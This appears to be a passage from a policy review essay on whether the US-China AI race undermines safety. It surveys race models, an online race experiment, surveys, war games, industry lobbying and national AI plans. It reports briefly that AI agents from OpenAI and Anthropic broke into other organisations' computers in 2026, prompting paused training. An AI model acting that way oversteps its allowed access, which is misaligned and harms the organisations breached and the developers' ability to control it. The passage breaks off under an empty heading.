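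Information therefore raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model but makes restraint easier in these two models. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot reward a rival's restraint, and learning that a race is close gives them a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. An inspector who reported only whether China was still training a large model would probably do more good than one who reported how capable the model was, though in practice it would be difficult to learn one without the other. Both models describe firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to the United States and China.

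### Putting numbers on a race between companies

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In it, three companies divide their compute between research, safety and customers. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

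The main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which racing companies take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calls the numbers illustrative.

| Case | Compute used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
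| A common rule sets their research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies race because each compares the benefits of delay with its own costs. For the industry as a whole, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the danger (measured as a cumulative hazard) by 0.25 percentage points, which covers the cost of waiting for profits. A single company requires a reduction of 8.3 points because it counts only a third of the danger its own research creates and could lose the prize by waiting. The risk of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points.

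Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model therefore assumes a race and works out how strong the contest would have to be to explain it, rather than predicting that companies will race. The benefit of a common rule also depends on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25% chance of catastrophe, the rule would lower it to about 4%, a much smaller improvement than from 75% to 6%.

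If only one company followed the common rule's limit, it would achieve much less. Its rivals would cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. Publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But Chinese developers could read the discoveries too, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model. The results therefore don't answer the objection that a rule binding only American companies would help China catch up.

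Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. Because the Accord doesn't limit speed, each company still gains just as much from going faster. If the audits led every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would put the remaining 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would be 4%.

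This may underestimate what audits can do. In Gan's model, each company chooses a fixed level of research and never responds to what it learns about the others, so an audit can't help them build trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, an outsider who revealed secret progress could make restraint possible. For that to work, the Accord would need to let the companies see some of the audit results, and Gan notes that it doesn't require anyone to publish them.

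### Assumptions that reverse the results

All of these models assume that precautions slow a developer down. If precautions slowed developers half as much in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk at an advantage of 0.3 and enmity of 1 would be 40% instead of 70%. If precautions didn't slow developers at all, developers would have no reason to cut them. Some precautions might help a developer win, since a hospital or an army has good reason to prefer AI that doesn't make dangerous mistakes.

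Slowing down also helps only if the extra time makes AI safer. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learned nothing from that time, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even under a common rule companies would go as fast as possible. If safety research needs the most advanced AI models, a delay would help most once those models exist.

Most of the models count only the competitors' own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about the rest of society's losses. Governments might care more about those losses than companies do, but a government is made up of people with different goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president facing an election might prefer a quick success even if a pause would be better for the country.

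The models can refute the claims that racing is always rational and that a pause always serves everyone's interests. Determining whether racing or a pause would better serve the United States and China requires knowing how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be, which nobody has measured. Experiments with human players can test whether calling something a race changes how people play.

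The American lead is just as hard to put into Armstrong and colleagues' formula, because the formula expresses a lead as a fraction of the time full safety would take. If making advanced AI safe takes 20 months, a six-month lead is an advantage of 0.3, and with enmity of 1 the risk of disaster is 70%. If it takes five years, the same lead is an advantage of only 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If six months is enough, the leader can take every precaution and still win, however much its rival fears defeat.

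## Laboratory experiments, survey experiments and simulation games

People who play a competitive game for money tend to take more risks after their opponent has taken one. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether calling the competition a race makes players less careful. The closest attempt, a survey of Americans published in 2019, found that messages about an AI arms race hardly changed people's views on policy. Experts who play simulation games about AI usually end up racing, but the games start with a race already under way.

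### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched strangers online in pairs. Each player ran a company competing with the other player's for "technological supremacy". The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the rest ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. More than half of the 338 were South African or Polish, and their average age was 28.5.

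In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid better.

| Choice | Steps forward | Points if the opponent is safe | Points if the opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who won after being unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

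Suppose a game in the 60% group lasts nine rounds. Two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7% and can expect about 103 points. If both are always unsafe, they can expect 27 points each.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The share of unsafe choices was 56% whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk would affect how often they chose unsafe development, and measured those attitudes by having each player choose one of six gambles, from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose unsafe development in the race.

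The 10% group chose unsafe development more often, 64% of the time, but this is weak evidence that higher risk makes people more careful. The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and the three groups played in different months, so players were not randomly assigned to a risk level. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics. At a maximum risk of 10%, two players who are always unsafe also do slightly better than two who are always safe, so players in that group had little reason to be careful.

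### Reacting to the opponent and falling behind

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players reacted to their opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe one. With that increase, a player who would otherwise choose the unsafe option half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

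Some of this apparent reaction may come from players who are reckless throughout. Such a player can provoke the opponent into unsafe moves and then stay reckless, which looks the same in the data as copying the opponent. The preregistered statistical method, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives odds only 1.3 times as high, narrowly missing statistical significance. The researchers warn against reading their estimates as cause and effect.

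The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind tended to be unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but they show the shares only in a chart, without percentages. Their estimates depend on what had just happened:

- After a round in which both had been safe, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 0.74. A player who would be unsafe half the time when level would be unsafe 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This result is barely significant, and it isn't significant in a version that leaves out players' first-round choices.
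- After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimate points the other way. Players who were ahead were then slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

The rules also make it hard to separate the effect of being ahead or behind from how cautious a player is. Each unsafe choice gains an extra half step, so the player who is behind is always the one who has been more careful so far. Giving some players a head start at random would be a much better test of whether falling behind makes people reckless.

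The setbacks in this game hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike the disasters people fear from AI. Players might be more careful if their risks could ruin their opponent too, or less careful if someone else shared the loss. A company with billions of dollars at stake also may not behave like a person playing for £2. The experiment is most useful as evidence that people respond to what their opponent does, as they do in the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to the results. Every player read the same description of a race, so the experiment can't show how calling it a race affects their choices.

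### Messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did vary the message, in a survey for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance then at Oxford University. The Future of Humanity Institute, which housed GovAI, reports that the survey covered 2,000 Americans recruited through the polling firm YouGov. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Some people read nothing more, and the others read one of three short news articles:

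- A nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- An article about risk said that the arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

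Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether people agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

The nationalist article had no clear effect on support for either policy. This result bears most directly on the 2018 argument, and it counts against the idea that a single message about staying ahead turns people against cooperation. The article on risk lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which is hard to interpret because a percentage change on an agreement scale depends on where the scale starts. The 27% could also be partly luck, since the article with the Hawking quotation warned of catastrophic war too but had no clear effect. Three articles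 and two policies make six tests. If none of the articles had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 26% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level.

The experiment could also have missed small effects. If the 2,000 people were split evenly, each group had about 500, and a difference of less than about six percentage points between two groups would be hard to tell from chance. A bigger problem is that even the comparison group had read about an arms race, so the experiment measured what an extra article adds to race framing. To measure the effect of the framing itself, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read about American and Chinese AI with no mention of a race.

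Many Americans saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both, and their answers on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead may therefore also want common safety standards.

In another experiment, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others emphasised ethics, and the researchers counted how many offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. The two themes were equally engaging, regardless of party, according to the researchers' own summary in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). This is some evidence that talk of competition doesn't especially influence policy-makers. However, the experiment measured only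 attention, and a legislator might click on a link about competition and come away wanting stricter rules.

### Recent surveys and polls

Researchers continue to run large experiments on opinions about AI, but not on the effects of calling it a race. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI hasn't become a more divisive political issue. Their experiment was about AI's effects on the economy and did not test messages about an AI race.

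*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international AI rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This would be consistent with rivalry making cooperation less attractive, but the two countries may instead have more to lose from rules that others help to write, because they have the leading AI companies.

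In polls, most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but how strongly they want it varies with the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important.

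Wanting to lead in AI doesn't seem to stop people from wanting rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in an April 2026 poll, a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that could mean giving up the lead to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that campaigns for responsible use of AI. These results suggest that mentioning China doesn't end public support for regulation, though it could lower it. A pollster could test this by leaving China out of the question for a random half of respondents.

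Polls also show that many Americans are wrong about who leads. Pew found that 36% think China is more advanced in developing AI and only 12% think the United States is, while 18% consider them equal and 33% aren't sure. If people accept more risk when they believe their country is behind, correcting this mistake might make them more cautious. In 2019, GovAI suggested that researchers test how opinions change when people are given accurate information about the two countries' abilities. Researchers could easily run this test now by telling a random half of survey respondents that American models are about four to eight months ahead.

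### Games with expert players

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, typically has four teams, which play governments such as those of the United States and China as well as technology companies. The developers had run 30 game events by December 2019, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). Their later paper on what they learned draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years.

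Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes the game developers' main conclusion about competition, that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms". In the game, companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often give it low priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying extremely powerful AI. The developers say concern about this has grown over time.

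These conclusions are plausible, and a player who used to work in government may think of moves that an online volunteer wouldn't. But "generally" is the facilitators' judgement, and people who run a game about an AI race may notice racing more readily than restraint. The players also know what the game is about. They risk nothing by starting a war, which may make them more aggressive than real officials, and an afternoon's game leaves little time to build trust.

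Moderators also influence what happens in these games. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision is evidence of what informed people might do under pressure, but the higher odds came from the moderator's own assumption. A moderator who thought that losing the chips would weaken China's army could have lowered them.

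RAND's Day After AGI exercises are newer and shorter. Rich Girven, who works on them, reports 52 sessions using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain that players discuss an acute crisis for American security with someone playing the president's national security adviser. Reports on individual scenarios summarise the discussions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, cover four sessions on a robot insurgency, in which players acted as senior American officials and recommended a response. The format is useful for finding out what a government would be unprepared for, but less useful for studying a race, because everyone is on the same side and no Chinese team can respond.

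### The untested link

The designs differ most in what the researchers deliberately changed from one group to another.

| Study | Who took part | What differed between groups | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | 338 people online | Maximum risk of a setback | Each safe or unsafe choice |
| GovAI survey | 2,000 Americans | News article about an arms race | Agreement with two policies |
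| Emails to state legislators | More than 7,300 offices | Emphasis on competition or ethics | Clicks and webinar sign-ups |
| Intelligence Rising | Invited players in 43 games | No planned comparison | Facilitators' experience |
| RAND exercises | 13 or 14 players in each of 52 sessions | Scenario | Summaries of discussions |

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument depends on race talk making people less willing to cooperate or less careful about safety. GovAI ran the only test of the effect on cooperation, a weak one that found no clear effect on the public. Nobody has tested the effect on safety. The laboratory experiment examined a later part of the argument, how competitors treat safety once they are racing. Players often took risks in the race, but because every player had a rival, the experiment doesn't show whether they took more risks than they would have without one.

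A small change to the laboratory game would test whether describing the situation as a race leads players to make more unsafe choices. Half the pairs would read that they are racing for technological supremacy, and the other half that they are two companies developing a technology. The points and risks would be the same for both groups. Judging by how much players varied in the 2026 experiment, reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points in unsafe choices would require about 360 players for each description. In practice it would require somewhat more, because the two players in a pair influence each other.

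Testing officials would be much harder because there are so few of them. If RAND had described the situation as a race in half of its 52 sessions and recorded whether each group recommended talks with China, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more between the two halves.

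## Speeches, plans and lobbying that use race language

No experiment has shown how race talk affects policymakers, but documents show who has used it since 2017 and what they wanted. American companies have cited competition with China when asking for military contracts, lighter regulation, and both tighter and looser chip controls. The American, Chinese and European governments all say they want to lead in AI. China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use and hardly mention AGI, though several Chinese company heads say AGI is their goal.

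### What companies wanted

The main study of the subject is *When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace the race narrative through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, and conclude that technology companies used it to promote export controls, partnerships with the military and reduced regulation. Lu sets out much of the argument in an article for Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits. The article gives examples rather than counts, so it can't show how much lobbying mentions China, or whether the same lobbying would have failed without those mentions.

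In 2017, the year of China's plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His notes for the hearing, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, also included the reply that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case anyone suggested it. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies using the same argument against privacy laws.

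Defence contractors used race language to sell software. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Rhodium Group's figures for data centres show American firms spending far more than Chinese ones, so Wang may have meant military spending, for which there is no reliable comparison. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, though the Pentagon might have bought the software anyway.

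Export controls are harder to explain as the result of companies persuading Washington that it is in a race. An official commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. But the controls that President Biden's officials introduced the next year cost Nvidia sales. Transformer traces them partly to officials who had worked at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. CSET received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Fear of AGI in the wrong hands, as well as profit, seems to have influenced the controls.

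Companies that agree there is a race disagree about how to win it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls. Nvidia has called controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had to lobby President Trump personally to persuade him to drop a ban on selling H20 chips to China. Huang argued that the United States was better off if China depended on American designs. Each company's advice suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese models, but both could still be right that there is a race.

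By 2026 the argument had reached social media. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by people in the technology industry was paying influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, published by *People's Daily*, adds from the same report that marketing agencies offered $5,000 per TikTok video, with sample lines such as "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!" The Chinese Communist Party, which owns *People's Daily*, has reasons to want American fears of China to look manufactured.

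Some people in the industry have suggested that Chinese propaganda is behind Americans' opposition to new data centres. Experts told Capelouto that this was far-fetched. Samm Sacks, who specialises in Chinese technology policy, thinks Chinese state media are exploiting a dispute that Americans were already having. Residents can object to data centres simply because of their electricity bills.

### The campaign against California's SB 1047

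In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

Chinese models were about seven months behind on average, so testing would have put China ahead on capability only if it had delayed American models by more than seven months. A few weeks of extra tests couldn't have caused that long a delay.

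The warning is more plausible for open-weight models. A company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so fear of liability for someone else's misuse might have stopped American companies from publishing weights. But SB 1047 never became law, and Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models anyway.

The Assembly passed the bill despite the campaign's warning about China, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The main reason he gave was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The warning may still have made the veto easier.

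Lobbyists tried again in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements included the line "we can't let China get the upper hand", as Arbel and Tokson report. The House approved the moratorium as part of a larger bill, but it didn't become law.

### OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan

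Early in 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI's reply of 13 March mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and let developers train on copyrighted material. It also argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership, and proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government.

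Thirty mentions of China don't prove much by themselves, because nobody can discuss selling chips to China without naming it. A better test is whether OpenAI would have wanted the same things if China had no AI industry. It would clearly still have wanted to sell ChatGPT to government departments and train on books without paying for them. Competition from China does give the copyright argument some support, because Chinese developers who train on the same books for free have lower costs. But that doesn't settle whether American developers should pay authors despite the disadvantage.

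Google and Anthropic used similar language. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported American "dominance" and wanted the government to remove barriers to deploying AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. Race language can therefore accompany requests for more government testing as well as less regulation.

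The submissions are weak evidence that companies gave the government the idea of a race. Trump had already ordered a plan in January 2025 to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted that phrase approvingly in its reply. Companies that wanted something from the administration had good reason to use its language. Altman's meetings with intelligence officials in 2017 are better evidence of a company influencing the government, although at least one official wasn't convinced.

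### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules because reaching the most advanced AI first matters more to its security. On this view, which Abiri sums up as "win first, tidy up later", a country that is ahead can set the rules from a position of strength.

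Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt more AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". Democrats also talk about beating China, but they more often argue that well-designed rules would help.

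Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice and rejects them all.

- **A lead will last.** Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those percentages are a poor measure of distance, but lags of four to eight months also suggest that a lead soon disappears unless the leader keeps moving. Someone who wants to race could reply that a short lead makes every delay more costly.
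- **Regulation slows developers down a lot.** Much of Abiri's evidence against this comes from environmental rules, where a review found generally small effects on competitiveness. A carmaker with years to prepare for a new emissions standard is in a much easier position than a laboratory six months ahead of its rival.
- **Being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.** Abiri answers that the same models would help hackers and people trying to make biological weapons. This is his best argument, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Americans even if an American company built it.

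How much a rule reduces a country's lead in AI depends on whether it delays releases or slows research. Suppose a test delays every release by a month, but developers keep working on the next model in the meantime. A six-month lead would shrink to five months and stay there. If a rule slowed research by 10%, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and be gone in five years. People who warn that regulation will lose the race rarely distinguish between these effects, although most safety tests are closer to delaying releases.

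Abiri also says that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates a "nearly irresistible argument" against meaningful regulation. California's Assembly and the United States Congress both resisted that argument. It may have more effect before a vote, if legislators don't propose rules because they expect to be accused of helping China. This effect would be hard to find in the records, which don't include bills that nobody wrote.

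### How common race language is

CSET's *Mainframes* examined three news sources and found that the number of articles describing AI as a competition had grown since 2012. But their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan, because total coverage of AI grew even faster.

The researchers also recorded why each article described AI as a competition. Most used the idea to explain events, but a growing share used it to argue for change or criticised it. Just counting the phrase "AI race" would not distinguish Arbel and Tokson's attack on the idea from other race talk.

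In a later, larger study, *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 for descriptions of AI as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. Competition was the most common of the four, but it could still be a small part of AI coverage because the comparison leaves out other ways of writing about AI, such as stories about medical discoveries or biased software.

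Both CSET studies predate ChatGPT and cover journalism rather than lobbying. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines what senators and witnesses said at hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries. IBM's Christina Montgomery argued for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The study is thematic, so its findings can't be compared with CSET's percentages. Measuring what share of speeches about AI in Congress mention China each year would show whether race talk has become more common or politicians simply talk about AI more.

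### What the official plans aim for

Governments choose the wording of a national plan more carefully than a president's posts, so the plans are a better guide to policy.

| Official text | Stated aim |
|---|---|
| China, New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| EU, AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Become "a global leader" in AI and improve competitiveness |
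| US, AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Achieve "global dominance" in AI |
| China, AI Plus, August 2025 | Spread AI applications through industry |
| China, 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Use AI across the economy and "explore development paths" for general AI |

The American wording is the most competitive, because only one country can be dominant while several can be global leaders. Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", so whether China's goal reads in English as being "a leader" or "the leader" depends partly on the translator. The Action Plan ties dominance to having the largest "AI ecosystem", not to reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

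Trump's own statements are vaguer. In 2026 he proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), without specifying what winning would mean. He also said that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and would stay ahead. This language has evidently not kept him from negotiating. According to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), by November the White House was calling its talks with China a dialogue on "superintelligence", and Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue them in Shenzhen.

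European officials use the idea of a race to argue that it isn't too late to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the race was far from over. The Commission published its plan two months later, and the gigafactories are its best-known proposal. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Officials used the same metaphor to justify public spending in Brussels and light regulation in Washington.

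Chinese officials use competitive language too. In 2018 Xi called for China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The official headline of that speech stressed self-reliance and practical applications. The computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the stronger race story comes almost exclusively from the West is therefore more accurate about a winner-takes-all race to AGI than about rivalry in general.

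In July 2026 China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai to promote AI governance. The Irish Times described the move as a bid for dominance in its headline, *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026). Both descriptions may be fair, because an organisation based in Shanghai could help countries agree on safety rules and also give China more influence over those rules.

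### Whether China is racing to AGI

China's plans suggest that its government has priorities other than AGI. Transformer reports that the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about helping the economy and coping with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan cautiously promises to "explore" paths to general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may refer only to AI that is useful for many tasks.

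Lohn (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China appears to be in a different race from the American companies. Lohn nevertheless thinks China may want to steal their model weights and training methods. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories can still use the best model in the world.

American companies benefit from the race story, so although it may be true, their warnings are weaker evidence for it than warnings from people with nothing to sell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI would tell Washington about a Chinese race to AGI with a probability of 95% if there were one and 80% if there weren't. Someone who was 50% sure there was a race should be only 54% sure after hearing OpenAI's warning. What Chinese founders say about AGI is weaker evidence for a similar reason, because talking about it helps them attract investors and researchers.

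Published plans may also leave out secret projects. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese version might be too. AI Plus is good evidence about the government's public programme, because thousands of local officials have to act on it, but poor evidence about a secret one. A secret project would still need many chips, and Transformer says the government has made no concerted move to pool its compute. But the largest clusters belong to companies, and the state could take them over fairly quickly.

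The most serious objection to the idea that China isn't racing is that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In the United States, too, companies rather than the government are building it, so comparing American companies' ambitions with Chinese government plans exaggerates the difference between the countries.

Chinese AI companies have less money. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, but Zhipu AI is a small company to use for this comparison. Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That is about four times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, though it probably includes a lot of ordinary cloud computing. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

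Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips, which makes their intentions harder to judge. In a paper for the Hudson Institute, Feith points out that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on compute wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories because they have fewer chips and less capital. China's emphasis on applications could be partly a response to the shortage. If so, its current plans are a poor guide to what it would do with seven times as many chips.

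The Chinese government's policy on American chips is better evidence of its aims than its plans are. It discourages most companies from buying the H200, whereas a government trying to reach AGI before the Americans would probably take every good chip it could get. A government preparing for decades of rivalry might refuse American chips to avoid depending on its opponent. But China makes exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which suggests that it also wants its leading companies to keep up. Most likely, some Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI with the government's general support, but the government isn't running a crash programme of its own.

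Some prominent Chinese scientists also expect AGI to come from a different approach. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science, think that AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, people looking for giant data centres could miss part of China's work on AGI, and some of the robots that outsiders count as diffusion would be part of that work.

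## What companies and governments did when safety cost them speed

Since 2025, AI companies and governments have weakened some safety measures because of competition and adopted others in spite of it. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an executive order on testing AI models, the clearest case of a leader putting the lead over China first. He signed a version of the order 12 days later. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote exceptions into their safety policies that depend on what competitors do, but they also stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

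| Who and when | What they decided | Rival given as a reason | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | Other developers | Strict safeguards protect fewer people once a similar model is available |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Won't pause without a significant lead | Other developers | The old promise was becoming hard to keep |
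| White House, May to June 2026 | Postponed an order on testing models, then signed a version | China | Fear of a licensing system |
| EU, July 2026 | Delayed rules for high-risk uses | None in particular | Technical standards were late |
| California, New York and Illinois | Passed AI safety laws | None | Congress hadn't acted |
| China, since 2023 | Made binding rules for AI services | None | Control of information |
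| OpenAI, August to November 2026 | Paused training twice and held back a model | None | Break-ins by its own agents |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Paused some training and tests | None | Break-ins by its own models |
| White House and six companies, September 2026 | Signed a voluntary Accord on audits | China, as a reason to avoid stricter rules | The measures cost little speed |
| United States and China, since September 2026 | Agreed on talks and an alert channel | None | An accident could hurt both |

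### Exceptions for competitors

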